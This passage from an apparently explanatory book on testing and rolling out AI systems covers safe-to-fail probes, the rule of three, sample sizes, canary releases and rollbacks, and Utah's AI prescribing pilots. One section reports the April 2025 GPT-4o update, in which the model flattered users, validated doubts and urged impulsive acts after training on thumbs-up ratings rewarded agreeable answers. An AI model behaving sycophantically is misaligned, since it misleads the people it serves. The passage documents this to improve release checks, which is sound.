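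### Evidence for Snowden's method

The ecological record is therefore only an indirect test of Cynefin-style probes, and direct evidence is scarce. Snowden reports that his procedure works well, but his firm earns money from it. Williams, Aveiro and colleagues (2024), in *A Tinkerer's Mindset*, studied safe-to-fail probes through online workshops and interviews with systems engineers. They concluded that probes could improve judgement in uncertain situations, though they call their evidence limited. Interviews can't establish that engineers make better decisions with probes, only that they find them useful.

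A fairer test would have some city departments use Snowden's procedure while others run their usual pilots. Researchers could then compare how many harmful surprises each group found early and how many bad projects it ended. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the method rests mostly on its reasoning, though some parts have better support. Stating a prediction in advance, for instance, helps guard against mistaking luck for success, with or without the Cynefin framework.

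### How to recognise a false probe

Officials can call almost anything a probe, and the word may help win council approval for a doubtful project. One sign of a false probe is that it tests only one option. If the city tries only AI drafts, any improvement will look like a reason to buy them, even if help with forms would have helped more and cost less. This mistake is easy to make, and Snowden notes that the examples in his own guidance slides are single probes, not parallel ones.

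A missing stop rule is another sign that a city's probe is really the small first stage of a rollout. A promise to "keep the situation under review" doesn't specify what observation would require action or who would have to act. Before the launch, a councillor could check for a stop rule by asking the probe's owner what result would end it within days.

The hardest sign to spot is that nobody has permission to fail. A probe can have a good stop rule that no one dares to use because the mayor has already announced the assistant or next year's budget includes the savings. Before it votes, the council can check the budget and look at what happened to the last official who ended a project early.

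## How many cases and how much time a probe needs

The draft-first probe in the north district covers 300 decisions. If it ended with no wrongful refusals, that would not rule out the possibility that the assistant had doubled their rate. Normally, about one decision in 1,000 in this office is a wrongful refusal. At twice that rate, there would still be about a 55% chance of seeing none in 300 decisions.

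### What a clean result proves

Let *p* be the chance that any one decision is a wrongful refusal, and assume for now that the decisions are independent of each other. The chance that *n* decisions include no wrongful refusal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

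Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean decisions, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is ten times the office's normal rate. The bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

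The rule became well known through the 1983 medical article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeated it for surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations. The 5% is only a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another level. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the bound after 300 clean decisions rises to about 1.5%.

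### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th, the system issues prescriptions by itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. (Nolla's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the middle stage covers about 500 further patients, which would make little difference to the sums.)

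If none of the first 100 patients has a side effect, the upper bound on its rate is about 3%. If none of the first 500 has it, the bound is 0.6%. For a rash that clears up when the patient stops using the cream, either bound is probably low enough to continue. For a permanent injury, 0.6% is alarming, because it would allow 60 injuries among the next 10,000 patients. If the injury affected one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no injuries in the first 500.

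These bounds make the software look slightly safer than the evidence supports. With the first 100 patients, doctors could correct a bad prescription before it harmed anyone, so those cases test the doctors and the software together. Only the other 400 test the software alone, and the bound for them is 0.75%.

Utah rules out the worst harms by limiting what the system may do, rather than by relying on patient numbers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. These limits are fail-safe guarantees against harms that a probe on 500 people can't rule out.

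The same office requires the software to agree with doctors at least 95% of the time before it can issue prescriptions alone. Agreement in 95 cases out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%. The office also allows no missed "hard stops", the conditions that oblige the software to block or refer a patient. The sample size for this test is the number of patients who should have triggered a stop. If there were only 20 such patients and the software caught them all, its true miss rate could still be up to 14%. But engineers can test fixed rules on thousands of invented patients without waiting for real ones.

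Other Utah pilots have similar gates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health's software, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Software with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first gate. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then it would already have been issuing prescriptions without prior approval.

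The state has also raised the requirement for Doctronic, a company whose software renews about 200 common medicines. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines. If there were five groups of equal size, a clean result would leave a bound of about 6% for each group under the old rule and 1.2% under the new one.

### A bound is not a best guess

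Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the risk can mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, includes an example in which 1% of deaths from sepsis were avoidable nationally, and a hospital that had changed its treatment saw no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, which makes the new treatment look six times as dangerous as the old one.

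They suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate of the risk when nothing has gone wrong, which gives 0.8% for 50 patients, and they take this as a sign that the risk fell. That seems too generous, because even if the risk had stayed at 1%, nothing would have gone wrong in 50 patients about 60% of the time.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known before the trial, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose tests on closed files left the city thinking the assistant's rate of wrongful refusals was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The chance of 300 clean decisions is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher rate. By Bayes' rule, a clean probe therefore cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 6%. This is more useful to a council than a bound of 1%, but it depends on the source of the 50%. If the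 vendor supplied that figure, the council should ask for the evidence behind it.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

When a harm is rare and grave, the rule of three soon demands an impossible number of trials. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked this out for driverless cars when the industry was young. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe, its developer would need

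3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and at the time no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Other safety questions called for hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate a car's safety before its release.

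Lorenzo Strigini, who studies the reliability of computer systems, defended the argument in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He pointed out that the calculation assumes that the car and its conditions don't change, and that the distance driven is the only evidence. But Waymo kept changing its software over its 270 million driverless miles. Besides driving, a developer can test parts, run simulations and build a safety case.

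To bound the rate of a harm at one in a million, the benefits office would need three million decisions without that harm, which is more than six years of the city's entire caseload. For harms that rare and serious, the city needs a guarantee or some other kind of evidence.

### Noticing a doubling

The rule of three works best for harms that rarely happen without the new system. Wrongful refusals also happen without the assistant, so the city has to compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a drug study with the same problem. The investigators planned to follow 1,250 patients who received the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none of them had developed liver problems, the investigators could have put the rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected some liver problems even without the drug, so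 they added comparison groups, one with 10,000 patients.

Suppose the city wants to notice if the assistant doubles wrongful refusals from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It first has to choose how often it will accept being wrong. Testing at the 5% level means that if the assistant makes no difference, the city has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does. A power of 80% means that if the rate really doubles, the city has an 80% chance of noticing.

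The required number of cases follows from these two choices. The city raises the alarm if the difference between the groups exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error measures how much the difference would vary by luck. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. If *p*₁ is the old rate, *p*₂ the new one and *k* the number of comparison cases for each AI case, the number of AI cases is

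*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*k*] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With equal groups, *k* is 1 and *n* is about 23,500. If 10% of decisions involve the assistant and the rest serve as the comparison, *k* is 9 and *n* falls to about 16,500. The table applies these figures to 40,000 decisions a month.

| Share of decisions with the assistant | AI cases needed | Comparison cases | Time | Extra wrongful refusals if the rate has doubled |
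|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,500 | 23,500 | 5 weeks | About 24 |
| 10% | 16,500 | 149,000 | A little over 4 months | About 17 |
| 1% | 15,700 | 1.56 million | More than 3 years | About 16 |

Reducing the AI's share of cases from 50% to 10% spares about seven people but takes three months longer. Reducing it to 1% spares hardly anyone else, because even an unlimited comparison group can't make up for having too few AI cases.

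A probe that is small enough to be safe may therefore be too small to be informative. With a cap of 300 decisions, the city would expect fewer than one extra wrongful refusal, but it would learn almost nothing about whether the rate had doubled. With 16,500, it would probably find out, but it would wrongly refuse about 17 extra households. If it skipped the larger probe and gave a harmful assistant to everybody, it would wrongly refuse 40 extra people every month. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a similar dilemma. Releasing driverless cars early might improve them sooner and save more lives overall, but crashes could turn the public against them.

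The city can partly avoid this conflict by measuring something more common than the harm. Suppose 5% of caseworkers' first drafts contain a serious error, and the city wants to know if the assistant's error rate is 10%. The same formula gives about 430 drafts in each group, and the city doesn't have to send any of them to claimants. This comparison doesn't show how many of the errors caseworkers would catch.

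To measure that as well, the city could run the large probe but have another caseworker decide every proposed refusal again before the letter goes out. The original decisions would still provide the data, while few of the mistakes would reach a claimant. If a quarter of the 16,500 decisions were refusals, this would add about 4,100 reviews. The original caseworkers shouldn't know which cases their colleagues will check, or they may read less carefully.

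### Looking before the end

Officials will check the figures as they come in, because they won't want to wait four months to learn that the assistant is refusing the wrong people. Each check is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. If the city tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a harmless assistant will set off a false alarm about 14% of the time. With weekly checks over four months, the figure is nearly a quarter. Repeated checks also make it easy to declare success too early, if officials hoping for shorter waiting times stop on a good week.

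Sequential tests correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would. With five looks, the city could test at about the 1.6% level each time, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% but raises the maximum number of cases it might need by about 23%. The city could instead set very strict thresholds at the start and relax them towards the end. That raises the maximum by only about 3%, but the city would detect moderate harms later.

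In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets investigators check the results after every case. It tracks how likely the results so far would be if the rate were 2 in 1,000, divided by how likely they would be if it were 1 in 1,000. This ratio starts at 1. Each wrongful refusal doubles it, and each other decision reduces it by about 0.1%. With the city's error rates, the probe stops with an alarm if the ratio reaches 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05) and with reassurance if it falls to 0.21 (0.20 divided by 0.95). Ten wrongful refusals in 4,000 decisions would bring the ratio to about 19 and end the probe with an alarm. If the first 1,560 or so decisions included no wrongful refusals, the probe would end with reassurance.

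On average, this test needs roughly 5,000 AI cases. Much of the reduction from 16,500 comes from treating the normal rate as exactly known. With that assumption, a test that checks the results only once, at the end, would need about 8,000 cases. If wrongful refusals always rise during the January rush, the test will count the increase against the assistant.

A stop rule can be stricter for graver harms. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers* describes a trial of a bacterium in healthy adults, whose organisers reported to a safety board after every ten participants. Thirty people took the bacterium for 56 days each, and either 29 cases of fever or three of sepsis among them would have halted the trial. The organisers would have expected about 10 cases of fever at the ordinary rate and about 21 at double that rate, so a doubling would usually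 not have halted the trial.

Some harms justify stopping a probe at once. In Utah's acne pilot, a severe adverse event immediately pauses autonomous prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. This rule works for events that hardly ever happen without the AI. But if the city stopped its probe at the first wrongful refusal, it would have a 98% chance of stopping in the first month even if the assistant did no harm.

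### Harms that arrive late or leave no record

All these calculations assume the city learns of every harm before it adds up the results. Suppose wrongful refusals come to light only on appeal, and an appeal takes three months. When the last of the 16,500 cases is decided, the city will know the outcome of only about a quarter of them. It should then stop adding cases and wait another three months before counting the harms.

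Some harms take longer to appear than any pilot lasts. Bacteria may become resistant to clindamycin, an antibiotic on Nolla's list, over years, including in people who never used the app. When a report claims "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm.

A probe reveals less when some harms go unrecorded. If only one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals, a clean record over 300 decisions leaves an upper bound of 5% on the true rate, not 1%, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about five times as many cases. The assistant may also reduce the share of people who appeal, perhaps by writing such confident letters that they give up. If wrongful refusals doubled while that share halved, the number of successful appeals would stay the same, and no sample size would reveal the increase. The city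 therefore needs to have independent caseworkers decide a random sample of refusals again, whether or not anyone has complained.

Drug regulators distrust voluntary reports for similar reasons. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients send in. They must instead apply the rule of three to their trial data, even though this can make a side effect that was not seen in the trials look more common than it is.

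About three months after the Doctronic launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly encouraging, but nobody can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious harm from it without the number of patients and a systematic search for harm. Medical practitioners were also still authorising every request, and the office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

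### One fault in thousands of cases

The rule of three treats each case as a fresh trial, but cases that share a model can fail for the same reason. Suppose the vendor updates the assistant every month, and one bad update could cause hundreds of wrongful refusals overnight. For that failure, the number of trials is the number of updates. After four clean months the city has 16,500 cases but only four updates, and the 95% upper bound on the chance that an update goes badly wrong is

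1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

The city learns much more about this risk by testing every update on old files before release than by collecting more cases. A clean result is also evidence only about the kinds of cases the probe included. If no self-employed claimant applied in the north district, 300 good decisions there don't show how the assistant handles business income.

### Randomising offices instead of people

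Random assignment prevents officials from giving the assistant only the easy claims. The simplest method is to toss a coin for each claim, but this works badly if people affect one another. A caseworker who learns a shortcut from the assistant's drafts may use it on claims from the comparison group. Claimants may share the assistant's advice with neighbours who never used it. These effects on people outside the treated group are called spillovers, and they can make the two groups look alike even when the assistant has changed both.

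The city can reduce spillovers by randomising whole offices or districts, so that people who talk to each other are mostly in the same group. The price is that cases in one office resemble each other. They share a manager, a local housing market and perhaps a careless habit, so 1,000 cases from one office tell the city less than 1,000 cases from all over town. Statisticians multiply the required number of cases by

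1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per office and *ρ* measures how alike they are.

Suppose the city has 40 offices that each decide 1,000 claims a month, and it gives the assistant to four of them. If wrongful refusal rates typically differ between offices by about 30% of the average, *ρ* is roughly 0.0001. Even a value this small lengthens the probe from just over four months to about seven and raises the number of AI cases to 28,000. Relying on only four offices would also be risky, because one bad manager could determine the result. Adding offices helps more than adding months, though it exposes more people at once.

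Randomising by office also misses some effects, because tips can travel between districts and some effects appear only when the whole city uses the assistant. Before choosing the groups, the city should ask caseworkers and claimants' advisers who talks to whom. If one debt charity serves three districts, for example, those districts belong in the same group.

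## Releasing software to a few users first, and taking it back

If the vendor updates the assistant every month, the city has to test a new version every month too. Software companies test new versions constantly, and many use a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them sooner than people. Companies give the new version to a small share of users, compare them with everyone else, and return them to the previous version (a rollback) if something goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who keep online services running, reports that changes to software or its settings trigger most of the company's incidents.

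### From shadow mode to everyone

A release usually grows in stages. The table shows how the city might introduce an update, with invented numbers.

| Stage | What the new version touches | Comparison | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Copies of 2,000 current claims | New drafts against the old version's drafts and the caseworkers' decisions | Every date and amount is right, and serious errors are no more common than before |
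| Staff only | 20 caseworkers who pose as claimants | Its answers against the benefit rules | Engineers have explained every odd answer |
| 1% | 400 decisions a month | Crashes, lost files and delays against the other 99% | No payment is late |
| 10% | 4,000 decisions a month | Corrections, waiting times and appeals against the other 90% | Results are no worse than an agreed margin, once appeals are in |
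| Everyone | 40,000 decisions a month | The whole city against one district that keeps the old version | The old version stays ready for six months |

In shadow mode, the software works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial. Jethro Kwong and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children described one in *The silent trial* (2022). Their model predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In earlier tests it had scored 0.90, meaning that, given one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney, it would rate the obstructed one as more likely to be obstructed 90% of the time. When the team ran it on new patients as they arrived, without showing doctors the predictions, the score fell to 0.50, no better than chance.

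The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. A benefits office could have the same problem after buying a new scanner, and shadow mode would reveal it before any claimant received a letter.

Web companies can do something similar by copying live traffic to a test system and discarding its responses. Google calls this teeing and warns that the test system can affect the live one if they share resources. In the benefits office, the worst case would be a shadow copy of the assistant that could still send letters, so the limits on the assistant's permissions have to apply to the copy too. Shadow mode also can't show how people will respond to the assistant, such as whether caseworkers will become careless about its drafts,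 because they never see them.

When staff use the software first, they can describe a fault precisely, and nobody's rent depends on the answers they get. But they know the rules and the software better than most claimants do, so they may never ask the question it answers wrongly.

Releasing software to 1% of users first is meant to catch severe faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a page about the company's own release tool, explains that a sample this small can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle change. It suggests waiting a few hours to a day before moving on to 10%, 50% and 100%, where finer comparisons become possible.

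Google advises that a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. A day may be enough for a music app, where a web request takes seconds, but a benefit claim takes weeks and an appeal takes another three months. With monthly updates, the city would never finish judging one version before the next arrived. It could install urgent security fixes quickly and release the other changes every six months.

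Both versions should run at the same time, or the city might blame the software for the effects of the January rush. The city also has to count each version's failures separately. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%, which engineers could easily overlook.

Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because they can contaminate each other's results and people lose track of what is running. Snowden recommends running several probes in parallel. Both can be right, because Snowden's probes compare rival ideas, while a canary checks one change for faults. The city can try three ideas in three districts, but it should avoid updating the software in any of them during the trial.

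### How much harm a small release prevents

Suppose a service has 100 million daily users, and an update contains a fault that hits one user in 10,000 each day. If the company gives the update to 1% of users and withdraws it after two days, the number of failures is

100,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 / 10,000 = 200.

If everyone gets the update for the same two days, there are 20,000 failures.

This calculation assumes that engineers notice the fault equally quickly in both cases. Suppose instead that one affected user in 100 reports the problem, and that engineers need 20 reports to recognise a pattern. In the full release, 10,000 failures a day produce 100 reports, so the engineers get 20 reports in about five hours, after 2,000 failures. In the 1% release, they get one report a day, so reaching 20 reports takes 20 days and also 2,000 failures.

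The canary prevents failures only after that point, while people investigate and reverse the update. If that takes another day, the 1% release causes 100 more failures and the full release 10,000 more. Small releases therefore help most when a fault is quick to recognise but slow to fix, and when engineers look for failures themselves instead of waiting for complaints. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated this search. Google's service analyses key measurements during a change, after which the release can continue, be rolled back or wait for a person to review it.

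The percentages don't transfer well to a small organisation. One percent of the city's decisions is 400 a month, so a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would appear about once every two years. The city needs larger stages, or the other kinds of evidence used when a probe has too little statistical power.

Companies also use an error budget to decide how much failure they can accept. They set a target, such as having the assistant answer 99.5% of questions without a fault, and the remaining 0.5% is the budget. If claimants ask 200,000 questions a month, the budget allows 1,000 failures. An update that failed on 20% of questions would use up the budget in 18 hours if every claimant had it, and in 15 days if 5% of claimants had it. Engineers can keep releasing changes until the budget runs out, and then they stop and make repairs.

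An error budget settles many arguments between people who want new features and people who want fewer faults. But it counts every failure equally, and making a claimant retype a question is much less serious than wrongly telling her that she doesn't qualify. Google acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the impact of incidents such as data leaks. The city should use error budgets only for failures that it has already decided to allow.

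There is some evidence that canaries work. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. The estimate appears in a post promoting the release tool Waze uses, and even if it is accurate, Waze needs other ways to prevent the remaining three quarters.

### An update that users liked

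In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

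The update had generally done well in the company's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before the launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

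OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

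The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in them. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

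OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so this failure was not a surprise in Clark's sense, but the company had no check that would block a sycophantic model from release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned in some cases to let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.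 The decision is evidence that OpenAI will now stop a launch, but it doesn't show whether the lessons of 2025 were the reason.

The benefits assistant could fail in a similar way. Claimants will prefer an assistant that tells them they qualify, at least until their claim is refused. As well as asking for ratings, the city could have testers pose as people who don't qualify but insist that they do, and count how often the assistant agrees.

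### Worse answers that went unnoticed for weeks

Anthropic took weeks to find the faults that affected its Claude models in August 2025. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug appeared on 25 August and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into computer code. The third began at about the same time and could make a model discard the most probable next word. It affected the smaller model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

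About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even a low rate of failures can reach many people who use a service heavily. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 45 messages has a chance of

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30%

of being affected at least once. In fact the failures weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. That concentrated the trouble on fewer people and gave them a much worse experience than the average suggested. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%, so customers there could reasonably have wondered what the others were complaining about.

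Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults appeared. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

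For its first 24 days, the first bug reached about as far as a 1% canary release would have. The small exposure limited the harm, but the company learned nothing from it because nobody had planned a comparison. If engineers had compared the quality of answers from each group of servers, they might have found the fault before 29 August.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, credits users' detailed reports with helping isolate the bugs. The company then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The criticism seems fair for the third bug, but unit tests would probably have missed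 the first, which depended on how requests moved between servers.

Claude Code had similar trouble in 2026, this time from three separate changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

- On 4 March the company reduced the tool's default "effort", so that it would think for less time and respond faster. Its own tests had found only slightly worse results, but users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
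- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Together with other changes to the instructions, this hurt the quality of its code. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

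The second change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Some staff were also using a different version of the tool from the public one.

As in 2025, early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. These faults were in the programming tool, not the servers, so they don't mean that the earlier repairs had failed. But they suggest that a company can improve its checks on one part of a system and then have much the same problem in another. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

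### Harms that a canary misses

A canary works best when a fault appears soon after the change, in the affected person's records, and in a form that engineers already measure. A crash meets all three conditions. The sycophantic update was hard to detect because its users liked it, and the bug in idle sessions was hard to detect because it occurred only in an unusual situation.

Slow harms are even harder to detect. If people gradually come to rely on a chatbot instead of friends, a one-day comparison won't show the harm, and their use of the product may even rise. Caseworkers' loss of skill would also look like success for months, because they would be approving good drafts quickly.

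Some harms reach people who never had the new version. Google warns that a response from the canary can change a user's next request, which may then go to the old version and alter its results. In a benefits office, a claimant might pass bad advice from the new assistant to a neighbour who is using the old one. If results worsen equally in both groups, comparing them shows no difference. Google therefore recommends also checking results against a fixed standard. The city could have independent caseworkers check a sample of advice from both versions and report either version if it makes too many errors.

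To detect slow harms, the city can keep one district on the old version for six months after the others have switched, and compare the results. This gives appeals, debts and lost skills time to appear. The district's residents would have to wait for any improvements, so the city should end the comparison early if the new version is clearly better. It should also give the district any urgent security fixes.

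### What a rollback leaves behind

Reversing an update can be technically simple. In a blue/green deployment, a company keeps two complete copies of its system, installs the update on one and directs users to it. To reverse the update, the company directs users back to the other copy. Google notes that this takes twice the resources, which may make a city's vendor reluctant to offer it.

Restoring only the older model may not be enough. When Anthropic tested its 100-word instruction more thoroughly, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7, the new model it was meant for, and the older Opus 4.6. A user who went back to the older model would still have had the harmful instruction. A rollback therefore has to cover the instructions, settings and data as well as the model, and someone has to know which versions of them worked together. Even a complete rollback can't undo what people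 have already done, such as acting on an impulse that ChatGPT encouraged over that weekend in April.

People also get used to software, which makes it harder to take back. OpenAI could withdraw the April update fairly easily because users had had it for only a few days. But GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from the menu. Many people protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that was still a large number of people for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

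Users protested again in November 2026, when OpenAI announced when it would retire GPT-5.6. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, quotes users who called the change "painful" and considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Such complaints come from the people who care most, so they can't show how the average user feels. They may also be as much about quality as attachment, since a newer model can be better at most tasks but worse at the one a user relies on.

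The best evidence of attachment comes from Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023 the company removed erotic role play, and many users said that their companion had become someone else. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt their companion was no longer the same were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. Their experiments supported this explanation of the reaction. In March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version, but users now knew that the company could change their companion overnight.

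Few claimants will grieve for a benefits assistant, though some may resent going back to a telephone queue. For the city, caseworkers' lost skills are likely to be a bigger problem. In Lambiotte's model, people who stop using AI do the job badly until they have relearned it. A rollback would put every caseworker in that position in the same week, perhaps with a backlog of faulty decisions to correct. Other organisations may also have come to depend on the assistant. A debt charity might have trained its volunteers to use it, or a housing office's software might read its summaries automatically, and either service could fail when the assistant is withdrawn.

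The city is still better off than a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies. But going back will get harder for the city with every month of use unless it deliberately maintains its ability to do so.

### Rehearsing the return

The city can test a rollback before it needs one. Engineers can start with a copy of the system, switching from the new version back to the old one while some claims are half finished. They should check that the old version can open files saved by the new one, that each claimant gets exactly one letter, and that every payment still arrives. They should also time the switch, because if it takes two days, the stop rule has to allow for two more days of harm.

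The next rehearsal involves people. Suppose the city's 200 caseworkers each decide ten claims a day with the assistant, which makes 40,000 in a month of 20 working days. The city switches the assistant off in one district for a week, and its caseworkers manage only eight claims a day. A rollback across the whole city would then leave

200 × 2 × 20 = 8,000

claims undecided after a month. The city could hire temporary staff, pay for overtime or give everyone more practice, but it has to arrange this before the assistant reaches all 40,000 decisions. Caseworkers in the rehearsal should also decide some claims whose correct answers are known, because they might keep up their speed by making more mistakes.

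The city can also use the same week to find out who else depends on the assistant. It should warn claimants beforehand and keep enough telephone staff to help them, but it could deliberately not replace the housing office's automatic summaries on the first morning, as long as someone is ready to send them by hand. If the housing office calls within an hour, the city has found a dependency missing from its list.

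## From a public-sector pilot to full scale

A city that knows how to withdraw its AI assistant still has to decide whether to offer it to everyone. Governments often run a pilot first, which is a limited trial of a policy or service. A software company can withdraw an update within days with few people noticing, but a pilot can last for years, and a politician may have promised the policy to the whole country before the results arrive.

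### Why some pilots cannot fail

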